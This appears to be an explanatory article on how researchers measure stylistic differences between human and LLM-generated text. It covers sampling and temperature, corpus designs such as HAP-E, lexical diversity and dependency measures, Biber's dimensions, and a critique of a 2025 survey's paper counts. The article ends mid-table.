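# The Linguistic Characteristics of Machine-Generated Text: What Is Known and What Larger Comparisons Should Test

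## What is meant by the style of machine-generated text?

Machine-generated text is text that a large language model (LLM) produces, such as a chatbot's answer, a product description or a short story. An LLM is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its output is usually grammatical and often passes for human writing, but linguists and computer scientists have found measurable differences between the two. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveys 44 studies of these differences. Most people would call them differences of style. Critics normally apply that word to authors with tastes and intentions, but the measurements do not depend on a model having either.

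### How a language model writes

An LLM writes one token at a time. A token is a whole word or, less often, part of one, and a typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token comes next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing the words "The study found that." The model might assign 8% to "participants," 6% to "women," 5% to "men," 3% to "students" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

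A system that always took the most probable token would write repetitive text, and the same text every time. Most systems therefore draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. The system raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the odds of "participants" against "students" in Barolo's example rise from 8:3 to 64:9, or about 7:1. At T = 2 they fall to about 1.6:1. Low temperatures give predictable text, and high ones give varied text that may become incoherent. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains that temperature does not change the model's knowledge, only how the system samples from it. Two other settings, top-k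 and top-p, remove the least probable tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. Users cannot always adjust these settings. Barolo notes that GPT-5 no longer offers a temperature setting.

The prompt is the text a model receives before it starts writing, and the probability of every word depends on it. A request for a condolence letter makes "sorry" more likely than a request for a lab report does. Chat applications also add a fixed prompt, so the same model may write differently inside ChatGPT and outside it. Any single output is one of many the model could have produced and reveals little about the model. Researchers therefore have to estimate a model's habits from many texts, and the estimate holds for the prompts and settings they used.

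Style also depends on the stage of training the model has reached. The first stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was." The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar for 2009, so that the output resembles a badly copied web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, responds to the same words with two sentences about Bush's time in office and stops.

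That further training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model practices next-token prediction on requests paired with good answers and becomes an instruction-tuned model. Preference training commonly follows. People, or models standing in for them, compare several answers to the same prompt. In the classic method, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Preference training rewards or penalizes whole answers rather than working token by token as instruction tuning does, and Lambert describes it as largely concerned with style. Both stages change the probabilities themselves, so tuning is a leading possible cause of the habits that readers notice in chatbots.

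### What linguists count

Models work with tokens, but linguists count other units. "Expand," "expands" and "expanded" are three word forms of one lemma, the dictionary headword "expand." A word's part of speech is its grammatical class, such as noun, verb or preposition. "Expansion" is a separate lemma, and linguists call it a nominalization because it is a noun formed from a verb. A clause is a group of words built around a verb, usually with a subject, and a sentence may contain one or more clauses. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or parts of speech. "The bus network" is a 3-gram of words, and determiner-noun-noun is the corresponding 3-gram of parts of speech.

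The terms "register" and "genre" both describe kinds of text. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language that belongs to a particular situation of use and has typical features suited to that situation. Friends in conversation use "I" and "you" and ask many questions because they are addressing each other, often about their own lives. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and needs these forms less. Biber and Conrad reserve "genre" for the conventional structure of complete texts, such as the way a letter opens and closes. Researchers studying machine-generated text mostly use the word more loosely, for any kind of text, such as news reports, essays, hotel reviews or scientific abstracts.

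### Style as a difference in rates

Herrmann, van Dalen-Oskam and Schöch (2015), in *Revisiting Style, a Key Concept in Literary Studies*, sort definitions of style into six types, which range from artistic value to any property that a computer can measure. Two of the six fit the comparison of human and machine writing especially well: style as a choice among more or less synonymous alternatives, and style as a departure from some norm. Together, they make style a difference in how often writers, human or machine, use the options that a language offers. For example, someone writing about diabetes can use "glucose" or "blood sugar." The linguist Karolina Rudnicka found that ChatGPT tended toward "glucose" and Google's Gemini toward "blood sugar," according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*.

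Herrmann and colleagues themselves prefer a broader definition, under which a text has a style even if nobody compares it with anything. That is reasonable for studying a single novel, but studying machine-generated text requires comparison, because "many nouns" means little unless we know how many nouns people use in the same kind of text.

Two invented sentences illustrate such options. The first relies on verbs: "The council expanded the bus network because residents complained that they waited too long." The second puts much the same content into nouns: "The council's expansion of the bus network followed complaints from residents about the length of their waits."

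| Feature | Verbal sentence | Nominal sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 14 | 17 |
| Verbs | 3 (expanded, complained, waited) | 1 (followed) |
| Clauses | 3 | 1 |
| Nouns | 4 | 8 |
| Nominalizations | 0 | 4 (expansion, complaints, length, waits) |
| Prepositions | 0 | 4 (of, from, about, of) |

Nouns make up 29% of the first sentence and 47% of the second. The sentences also differ slightly in meaning, because the first gives the complaints as the reason for the expansion, while "followed" in the second gives only the order of events. The counts depend on the counting rule as well. A program that looked for nominalizations by endings such as "-tion" and "-ment" would miss all of them except "expansion," and would catch that one only if it also accepted "-sion."

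Either sentence could come from a person or a model. A preference for one pattern becomes a matter of style only when it recurs, and it can then be measured as a rate. Biber and Conrad make this point about registers, very few of which have words or structures of their own. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, for example, but in different proportions. Biber (2012) observes that most features vary along a continuous range of frequency rather than dividing neatly into frequent and rare ones. A style marker is therefore a word, punctuation mark or structure that one source uses measurably more or less often than another, and seldom one that always appears in one source and never in the other.

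A word can be much more frequent in machine text than in human text and still be absent from most machine-generated texts. Suppose that a word occurs 5 times per million words in human text and 50 times per million in machine text. This tenfold difference would be easy to see in a large corpus (a collection of texts assembled for study), but a machine-generated text of 500 words would have only about a 2.5% chance of containing the word. A common feature can provide evidence in every text, even when the ratio is far smaller. If nouns made up 25% of human text and 30% of machine text, a 500-word text would contain about 125 nouns if a human wrote it and about 150 if a machine did.

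Biber and Conrad use "style" only for features that reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period, and "register" for features that serve a purpose. By their definitions, some of what researchers call machine style may be a register used in the wrong situation, as when a chatbot answers a casual question in the noun-heavy prose of a report. A study needs human texts from the same situation to tell the two apart.

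### From word lengths to ChatGPT

The statistical study of writing style, or stylometry, is much older than computers. In *The Characteristic Curves of Composition*, the American physicist Mendenhall (1887) proposed identifying authors by a spectrum, as chemists identify elements. For each text, Mendenhall plotted how many words per thousand had one letter, two letters, and so on. The first thousand words of Dickens's *Oliver Twist* contained 235 three-letter words and 175 four-letter words. Mendenhall assumed that words of each length recur "with definite relative frequencies" in any one author's work, an early form of the idea that style consists of how often a writer uses particular features.

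Mendenhall also saw that texts with nearly the same average word length can differ in their mix of short and long words. Two consecutive thousand-word passages from Thackeray's *Vanity Fair* contained 4,507 and 4,508 letters, but their curves differed visibly. (The two bus sentences above average 5.6 and 5.4 letters per word, despite their very different grammar.) The curves had mixed results as a test of authorship. They distinguished the philosopher John Stuart Mill from the novelists, since his most common word length was two letters, which Mendenhall attributed to a liberal use of prepositions. But the curves for Dickens and Thackeray, based on ten thousand words each, were surprisingly similar. Mendenhall guessed that a reliable curve would require a hundred thousand words.

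In 1901 Mendenhall returned to the method with paid assistants and a tabulating machine, hoping to show that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays. American Scientist's *Belles lettres Meets Big Data* (2014) recounts that the assistants counted 400,000 words of Shakespeare and 200,000 of Bacon. Shakespeare's curve peaked at four letters and Bacon's at three, which appeared to rule Bacon out. But a later article in Popular Science Monthly argued that the curves depended mainly on the form of composition, with different shapes for light conversation, drama, fiction, essays and scientific prose. If so, plays and essays would produce different curves even if the same person wrote both. The same objection applies to any study that compares a chatbot's essays with human forum posts and attributes the whole difference to the machine.

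Later researchers looked for features that depend less on subject matter. In the 1960s Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted common words such as "also," "an" and "by" to decide which of the disputed *Federalist Papers* came from Alexander Hamilton and which from James Madison. Writers use such words on any topic and hardly notice them. In 2002 John Burrows introduced Delta, a still widely used measure of the stylistic distance between texts. More recently, neural language models have made authorship attribution more robust, but *Sui Generis* (2024), a study of Latin authorship, points out that their decisions are harder to explain. A program may sort texts correctly without showing a linguist how they differ.

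After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people could use it for ordinary writing, so the old question of who wrote a text now included whether a machine had written it. Studies of machine-generated text quickly multiplied. Many aimed to describe its language, while others built detectors and reported which features helped most with detection. Terčon and Dobrovoljc drew on both kinds for their survey.

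### Why researchers study it

One practical reason to study the style of machine-generated text is misuse. Anyone can now generate a hundred reviews of a hotel they have never visited, or a scientific paper about an experiment that nobody ran. Clumsy language used to give some frauds away, but Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy program at the Poynter Institute, told the Reuters Institute of a worry that typos and poor grammar no longer expose scammers. Style markers could provide new warning signs, but they would indicate only that a model worded the text. A scientist who writes in a second language may use a model to describe real results, and the text will still contain the markers.

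Linguists use corpora as evidence of how people write, but Terčon and Dobrovoljc ask whether they can still assume that people wrote the texts in them. The Reuters Institute cites data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, indicating that models write a narrow majority of new web articles. If such articles enter a corpus unnoticed, a sudden rise in a word's frequency may reflect the release of a new model rather than a change in people's word choice. Some researchers have turned to conversational podcasts, where it is safer to assume that the speech is human and unscripted. Podcasts don't help researchers who study written language, who need a way to estimate how much of a collection is machine-generated.

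Finally, people want to know how well models write. Mahadevan says most editors would find AI prose "empty." Emptiness is hard to count, but counts can test parts of this complaint, such as whether a model repeats itself or favors sweeping statements. Whether a feature is a fault also depends on the register. A string of nominalizations may save space in a scientific abstract but spoil a bedtime story. Polish is also a poor guide to substance. The computational linguist Tom Juzek told the Reuters Institute that people had always been too quick to infer good content from good form, and that ChatGPT broke the link between the two.

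## How do researchers compare human and machine writing?

A fair comparison of human and machine writing keeps everything except the writer the same, including topic, purpose, length and intended reader. Researchers mostly use one of four designs, none of which does this completely.

| Design | What the model receives | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from a title or topic | A title, summary or description | Topic and kind of text | Content, length and background knowledge |
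| Continuing a human text | The opening of the text | Topic, register and opening | The direction the text takes next |
| Rewriting a human text | The whole text | Topic and most of the content | How freely the model edits |
| Before and after chatbots | Nothing from the researchers | Publication or assignment | Who used a model, and anything else that changed over time |

### What each design controls

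The title-or-topic design resembles an ordinary user's request. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) built their prompts from information attached to human texts, such as the title of a how-to article or the one-sentence summary of a BBC news report. The prompts did not describe how such a text should sound. This reveals a model's default habits, but some of the measured difference may come from what the prompt omits. The model had to generate a news report from one sentence, without the facts and quotations the BBC reporter had.

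A model that continues a human text gets a sample of the style as well as the topic. Nieth and colleagues object that the sample already contains the patterns of the register, so the model only has to continue them. This is a good objection if researchers want to test whether a model can write in the style of a news report without an example. But the sample is an advantage when they are looking for persistent differences from human writing, because a difference that remains after several hundred words of human example is hard to attribute to a vague prompt.

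In a rewriting study, each human text serves as its own control. For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was asked to improve every story, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, and simply to rewrite it, which produced 2,700 rewrites in total. Van Nuenen then used a language model to score similarity in meaning. Originals and their rewrites averaged 0.84 to 0.90 across the three models, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, so the rewrites had mostly kept the content. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used a similar design with Reddit posts and scientific papers written before ChatGPT, which rules out earlier editing by a chatbot.

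Rewriting studies also need a baseline for how much human editors change a text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) provides one for essays. Human revision typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%, while models making minimal edits cut pronouns by 31–56%. But rewriting studies measure how models edit, and models may behave differently when they write from scratch.

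Before-and-after studies compare texts from before and after language models came into wide use, so researchers don't need to prompt a model for samples. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) tracked words in 14 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 and indexed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. From the words that had become more common than earlier years would predict, they estimated that models had processed at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) analyzes full papers and reports excess LLM vocabulary in 89% of them by the end of 2025. The two figures come from different years and methods, and a full paper offers many more occasions to use a model than an abstract does.

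This design captures real use, but nobody knows which texts involved a model, and vocabulary also changes for other reasons. Covid, for example, changed the words in medical abstracts, though Kobak and colleagues found that LLMs had a larger effect. Keeping the task constant removes some rival explanations. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,619 reports from one university course between 2021 and 2025. Students chose from the same four datasets every semester, and the researchers treated 2023 as a transition year. The students' style moved toward that of LLMs, but it also moved toward that of published statisticians, and the LLM texts in the comparison were continuations of journal articles. Part of the shift may therefore have been toward academic prose in general.

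### Building the HAP-E corpus

Those journal continuations came from the Human-AI Parallel English corpus (HAP-E). To build it, researchers started with 12,000 texts, 2,000 from each of six types: academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs, and film and television scripts (Reinhart, 2025, *Human-AI Parallel Corpus*). They took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each text and gave the first to six models, each of which wrote roughly the next 500 words. They then compared each continuation with the second human chunk, which they had withheld from the models.

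Two of the models were GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini, both instruction-tuned. The other four were versions of Meta's Llama 3, in two sizes, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned model. The base models received only the human text, while the tuned models were also told to continue it in the same style, tone and diction. HAP-E's base and tuned models therefore differ in their prompts as well as in their training. The instruction is hard to avoid. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), a similar project, found that tuned models tended to treat the text as a problem to solve, answering questions in it, summarizing it or rating it.

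When a model refused to continue a text, for instance because it was violent or sexually explicit, or produced fewer than 100 words, the researchers removed that text for all six models. They kept 8,290 texts, each with two human chunks and six machine chunks, for a total of 66,320 chunks. All six models can be compared on the same openings. This removed 31% of the original texts, and disturbing passages were more likely to be lost. The academic part shrank from 2,000 texts to 1,227, according to Colando and colleagues, who used continuations of these articles by newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

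### Rates and effect sizes

Most comparisons start with a rate, usually per thousand words:

rate = 1,000 × occurrences ÷ words in the text

Suppose a 450-word human text contains 9 nominalizations and a 600-word machine text contains 18. The machine text has twice as many, but its rate is only 1.5 times as high (30 per thousand words, compared with 20). Rates from short texts are also coarse. One occurrence in a 500-word chunk adds 2 per thousand, so the rate of a rare feature jumps between 0, 2 and 4, and researchers need many chunks to estimate it well.

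A ratio doesn't tell us whether a difference is large beside the ordinary variation among texts. Cohen's *d* does, because it divides the difference by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. There are two common versions:

pooled *d* = (machine mean − human mean) ÷ standard deviation of the texts

paired *d* = mean change ÷ standard deviation of the changes

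The pooled version combines the spread of the human texts with that of the machine texts. The paired version requires matched texts, such as originals and rewrites. Here are invented rates of contractions per thousand words in four stories:

| Story | Original | Rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| B | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| C | 30 | 26 | −4 |
| D | 40 | 33 | −7 |
| Mean | 25 | 20 | −5 |
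| Standard deviation | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.4 |

The pooled *d* is about −5 ÷ 12.4 = −0.4, and the paired *d* is about −5 ÷ 1.4 = −3.5. Both are correct. The originals and rewrites overlap a great deal in this feature, so contractions would be a poor way to tell them apart, but the model removed a similar number from every story. Van Nuenen uses the paired version for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, and the pooled version for features such as function words and punctuation. A *d* of 1 therefore means something different for each group of features, and averaging over all of them mixes two scales.

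### Measuring variety of vocabulary

The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). "The cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat" has 11 tokens but only 5 types, so its ratio is 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45. The first five words have a ratio of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer because every word adds a token, but repeated words such as "the" add no new types.

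Type-token ratios are hard to compare when humans and models write different amounts. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a comparison of reviews of scientific papers, human reviews averaged 155 words and had a type-token ratio of 0.73. Reviews from 12 models averaged 194 to 516 words, with ratios of 0.57 to 0.70. The paper concludes that the models used a less diverse vocabulary, but longer texts tend to have lower ratios even when the vocabulary is equally diverse. Length can't explain all the differences, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest reviews of the 12 models and also had the lowest ratio.

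The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) reduces the problem by measuring stretches of equal length. A window of fixed size moves through the text, usually one word at a time, and MATTR is the average of the ratios in all the windows:

MATTR = (TTR₁ + TTR₂ + … + TTR_W) ÷ W

Here W is the number of windows. With a window of five words, the cat sentence has seven windows, with ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, so its MATTR is 0.80. Real studies use much longer windows and need to keep the window size fixed across texts. *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) describes a version whose window is a tenth of the text, which makes the score depend on text length again.

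The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) asks how long a text can go before it becomes repetitive. A program reads from the start and updates the type-token ratio after each word. When the ratio falls to 0.72, the program counts one factor, resets the ratio and continues. A leftover stretch at the end counts as part of a factor: if its ratio has fallen to 0.86, halfway from 1 to 0.72, it adds 0.5. The program then repeats the process from the end of the text backward. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that imitate patients with depression, gives the formula:

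MTLD = ½ × (N ÷ F_forward + N ÷ F_backward)

N is the number of words and F is the number of factors. A 480-word text with 6 factors counted forward and 6.4 counted backward scores ½ × (80 + 75) = 77.5. Higher scores mean more varied vocabulary. The measure is unstable for very short texts, so *PSI-Bench* applies it only to conversations with at least 100 tokens from the patient. Both MATTR and MTLD describe variety within a single text, so a model could score well on them even if its stories resemble one another.

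### Measuring distance between related words

Grammatical analysis links each word in a sentence, except the main one, to a word on which it depends. In "He buys a book," the main word is "buys." "He" and "book" depend on "buys," and "a" depends on "book." The usual dependency distance is the difference between the positions of the two words, so neighbors are 1 apart. The mean dependency distance of a sentence with n words is:

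MDD = sum of the distances ÷ (n − 1)

The distances here are 1 for "he," 1 for "a" and 2 for "book," so MDD = 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33. Psycholinguists widely regard longer distances as harder to process, because readers have to remember one word until they reach the other.

The mean distance depends on small decisions about how to count. *The Distribution of Dependency Distance and Hierarchical Distance in Contemporary Written Japanese* (2025) notes that some linguists count only the words between two linked words, which would give neighbors a distance of 0 and this sentence a mean of 0.33. *Language Complexity Measurement as a Noisy Zero-Shot Proxy for Evaluating LLM Performance* (2025) analyzes the same sentence in Swedish and lists the main word with a distance of 0. If that zero is included, the mean is 1.0.

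Mean distance also depends on sentence length. "He buys a very old book" has a mean distance of 2.0, although its structure is hardly more difficult. In the human news articles of *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023), the mean rose from 2.37 in sentences of up to 10 words to 4.01 in sentences of more than 40. The study therefore compares human and machine sentences within bands of similar length. Otherwise, a model's longer sentences could be mistaken for a tendency to connect distant words.

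### Multidimensional analysis

Linguistic features tend to vary together. A text with many contractions usually has many uses of "you" and relatively few nouns, because all three are typical of conversation. Multidimensional analysis, which Biber introduced in 1988, uses such patterns to reduce dozens of feature counts to a few scores.

Biber counted 67 features in spoken and written English from 23 registers. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding variables that rise and fall together, then sorted them into groups and gave each feature a loading that shows how strongly it belongs to a group. The University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* lists the loadings. In the first group, private verbs such as "believe" have a loading of 0.96 and contractions 0.90, while nouns have −0.80 and word length −0.58. Biber interpreted each group by asking what its features do in communication.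 The original analysis produced seven dimensions, but the last was weak, and studies of machine-generated text generally use six:

| Dimension | Features that raise the score | A high-scoring register |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational production | Private verbs, contractions, "you" | Telephone conversation |
| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns | Romance fiction |
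| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which," nominalizations | Official documents |
| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | Infinitives, "will," verbs such as "insist" | Professional letters |
| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract information | Passives, connectives such as "consequently" | Academic prose |
| 6. Elaboration of information in real time | "That" clauses, demonstratives such as "this" | Speeches |

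Most researchers keep Biber's groups and place new texts on them in four steps:

1. Count each feature and convert the count to a rate per thousand words.
2. Standardize the rate: subtract the average of a reference corpus and divide by its standard deviation. The result is a z-score.
3. For each dimension, add the z-scores of the features with high positive loadings and subtract those of the features with high negative loadings. *Introduction to the mda.biber R package* gives 0.35 as the conventional threshold in either direction.
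4. Compare the total with the scores of known registers.

Suppose the reference texts average 180 nouns per thousand words, with a standard deviation of 36. A text with 234 nouns per thousand has a z-score of (234 − 180) ÷ 36 = 1.5. Standardizing in this way gives rare features as much weight as common ones. If the text's other z-scores are 1.0 for word length, 0.8 for prepositions, −1.0 for private verbs and −0.7 for contractions, these five features contribute (−1.0 − 0.7) − (1.5 + 1.0 + 0.8) = −5.0 to dimension 1. The full score uses more than twenty features. Biber's telephone conversations scored about 35 and official documents below −15, so −5.0 would move the text toward the informational end.

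Biber's dimensions make studies comparable, but they come from human English of several decades ago and may miss features peculiar to machine-generated text. Researchers can instead run a new factor analysis on their own texts, as *Introduction to the mda.biber R package* does with a collection of student papers, but other studies can't use the resulting scores directly. Languages other than English need their own analysis. For Czech, Milička and colleagues use a model with 137 features and eight dimensions.

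Scores also shift within a single human text. When Milička and colleagues split human English texts in two, the second parts scored 1.5 points lower on dimension 1 on average. They measure each model's deviation against this human variation, and their Charles University benchmark ranks models by the result.

Averages can match even when one group of texts is far more uniform than the other. Nieth and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of Biber's 67 features, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A mathematical function gives each pair of texts a similarity between 0 and 1, and then:

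MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among machine texts − 2 × average similarity between human and machine texts

If the two groups have the same distribution, the distance between them is 0 apart from sampling error. To estimate that error, the researchers repeatedly drew two sets of human texts and measured the distance between them. With 600 texts in each set, this distance seldom exceeded about 0.0025 in any of five registers. The texts from all seven models they tested were farther than that from the human texts.

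### Classifiers as evidence

A classifier learns to use a text's features to predict who or what wrote it. The HAP-E researchers trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 75% of the documents and tested them on the rest. Success on unseen texts shows that the features carry information about the source, and ranking the features by their contribution shows which differences matter most for the predictions.

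A random forest can rank nominalizations among the most useful features for distinguishing human from machine text without showing which contains more of them, so researchers also have to compare the rates. Features can also overlap. Nominalizations tend to be long words, so a classifier that already uses word length may gain little from counting nominalizations. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that human and machine writing do not differ on a feature.

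A regression is easier to interpret because it gives each feature a weight, whose sign shows which kind of text the feature goes with. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) uses one to compare human and LLM-modified scientific text. The regression's mean AUC was 0.65, meaning that it would correctly rank a random pair of texts, one of each kind, about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its weights therefore deserve only modest confidence. When the study repeated the analysis on a second corpus of paraphrased texts, one pattern, a human preference for words that express trust, did not reappear.

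### What can distort the counts

Researchers rely on taggers, programs that label words and structures, and different taggers count differently. *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* explains that Biber's original program is not generally available, but others can rebuild it from his published descriptions. Reinhart used a program called pseudobibeR, Nieth and colleagues used pybiber, and Milička and colleagues used a third. Reinhart defines nominalizations as nouns ending in "-tion," "-ment," "-ness" or "-ity." That rule misses nouns such as "expansion" and would count "city" unless the program made an exception.

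Tagging errors that affect human and machine text equally may largely cancel out. But podcast transcripts full of false starts are probably harder to tag than a model's tidy imitation of a podcast, and the extra errors could look like a difference in style. As an alternative to a tagger, *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) analyzes sentences with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed grammar that linguists developed for research on language.

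Differences in length can distort a comparison even when a study uses rates, because openings, middles and endings have different styles. A complete 400-word machine story includes an ending, but the first 400 words of a long human story don't. Nieth and colleagues cut every text to between 400 and 440 tokens and, for fiction, asked the models for only the beginning of a story.

Some oddities in machine text come from the chat format or from a model breaking down. In HAP-E, the tuned Llama models used the word "continuation" unusually often, partly because some outputs began with a statement that the continuation of the text would follow. The base version of Llama 3 8B used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one output repeated it 308 times. Researchers can detect this kind of repetition by counting how many texts contain a word as well as how often it occurs.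 To avoid chat phrases, Nieth and colleagues supplied the polite opening themselves, so that the model could go straight to the story.

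## Which models, genres and languages has the research covered?

Most published comparisons of human and machine style are about English text from OpenAI's models, much of it academic or journalistic. The best evidence for this is Terčon and Dobrovoljc's October 2025 survey, in which they classified 44 papers by level of language (vocabulary, grammar or other), model family, genre, language and approach to prompting.

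### How the survey chose and sorted its papers

Terčon and Dobrovoljc searched Google Scholar and ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, using phrases such as "AI generated text" and "linguistic characteristics." One of them read the results and decided which were relevant. A paper had to study a model based on the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's LLMs, and report concrete findings about how machine-generated text differs from human text.

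This search method is reasonable for a first overview, but nobody could repeat the search exactly because the survey gives no search dates or count of rejected papers. Requiring concrete findings may also have favored papers that found differences, although the survey includes one that found no differences in parts of speech.

| What the papers covered | Papers (of 44) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25 |
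| More than one model family | 15 |
| English | 40 |
| Japanese | 2 |
| Chinese | 2 |
| Scientific texts | 14 |
| News articles | 10 |
| Essays | 10 |
| More than one prompt wording | 9 |
| Extensive comparison of genres | 1 |

The papers cover 11 languages, but eight of these appear in only one paper each, and four of the eight (Arabic, Indonesian, Russian and Urdu) come from the same paper. At least 12 papers included more than one genre, but only Tony Berber Sardinha's 2024 study compared genres at length, using essays, academic texts, news and conversations from GPT-3.5. None of the nine papers that used several prompts examined how the linguistic features of the output changed from one prompt to another.

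Terčon and Dobrovoljc recommend studying more models, especially open ones with documented training, and more languages, including those with few digital resources. They also suggest testing several prompt wordings and comparing machine-generated text across models, genres, languages and prompts, as well as with human writing.

### Checking the survey's inferences

Of the surveyed papers, 25 (57%) used a named model other than GPT-3.5. By the survey's own classification, 18 papers used GPT-3.5 alone. Another seven used it alongside other models, and 19 did not use it, though one of those did not name its model. Terčon and Dobrovoljc write that only about 43% of the papers used a model other than GPT-3.5, but 43% is the share that did not use GPT-3.5 at all.

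The evidence is still narrow, but it is concentrated on one company more than on one model. Thirty of the 44 papers used only OpenAI models. The survey counts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as separate families, so five of the 15 papers with more than one family compare only OpenAI models.

The figure of 15 is also too low by at least one. The survey lists *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* under the first version of Meta's LLaMA, but the published paper also used Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, which belong to two other families. The entry may reflect an earlier draft, since *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes the 2023 preprint as a study of four Llama models.

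Sorting models by family also hides their stage of training. All six models in that news study were base models, while the GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT had been through instruction tuning and preference training. A reader might attribute a difference between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 to the company when it could come from the stage of training.

Terčon and Dobrovoljc conclude that asking a model to rephrase a human text brings its style closer to human writing. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In two papers, detectors did worse on human texts that a model had rephrased than on texts that it wrote from a title. Neither paper measured how the style had changed, and detectors may also do worse because rephrased text keeps much of the original wording.

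### Why counting papers can mislead

Terčon and Dobrovoljc summarize findings mostly by reporting how many papers agree. This method, which statisticians call vote counting, counts each paper equally, regardless of its sample size or the size of the difference it found.

Counting the studies that do and do not find a difference can mislead. Suppose that human and machine texts differ on some feature by 0.3 standard deviations. A study with 30 texts of each kind would find a statistically significant difference only about 21% of the time, so if ten teams ran such a study, about two would report a difference and eight would not. An eleventh team with 1,000 texts of each kind would almost certainly find one. The count would then be three for and eight against, even though the difference is real and the eight small studies do not contradict it. Very large studies create the opposite problem.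 With 10,000 texts of each kind, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would usually be significant, although no reader would notice it, and it would count the same as a difference 20 times as large.

The survey's strongest claim about vocabulary rests on a count of papers. Seven found machine-generated text less lexically diverse than human text, and Terčon and Dobrovoljc say that only two disagree. But five of the seven used GPT-3.5, so the majority partly reflects repeated results about one model. The two that disagree also used GPT-3.5, but they compared it with people writing in a second language, whose vocabulary may be smaller. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* says the assumption that humans use a more diverse vocabulary is safer for older models and for human texts by professional journalists.

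The survey also describes a mixed result. Steffen Herbold and colleagues (2023) found that human essays were more lexically diverse than those of GPT-3.5 but less diverse than those of GPT-4, so the result can't be counted as a single vote for or against "machine-generated text" as a whole.

The 44 papers are also not independent of one another. Two came from the same 2024 shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same data, and two more came from a 2023 shared task. BLOOM, a multilingual model, is the survey's most studied open model mainly because these four papers used it, and only one other paper did.

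### A review of "humanness"

In a smaller review, *Comparing the Humanness of Machine-Generated and Human-Authored Text* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, 2026), Toney, Bode and colleagues cover 17 papers published up to 2024, with GPT-4o among the newest models. They include readers' impressions, coherence, rhetoric and emotion. Like Terčon and Dobrovoljc, they complain that most papers did not vary the prompt and that too few compared several models. The two reviews share some of their evidence, including the paper that introduced the HAP-E corpus, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they had reviewed entirely different papers.

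Toney and colleagues define humanness as the properties of language that make a text seem authentically human to readers. Humanness so defined depends on the reader, and it may also change over time and differ between language communities, since each has its own norms. They therefore call for more varied groups of judges, studies that follow readers' judgments over time, and work in more languages.

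Whether a text sounds human is a different subject from the one Terčon and Dobrovoljc survey, because readers may disagree about it, while the rate of nouns in a text is the same for every reader. *TURING* (2026), a study of how well people identify AI-generated text, supports the distinction. Several personal characteristics of the judges affected their accuracy, though age did not. After statistical correction, the linguistic features of the texts had no robust effect on the judgments. Readers may therefore miss a difference that linguists can measure, and a text may seem artificial for reasons that linguists have not measured.

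### How old are the models?

Many of the models behind these findings are several years old.

| Model family | First public release | Papers in the survey |
|---|---|---|
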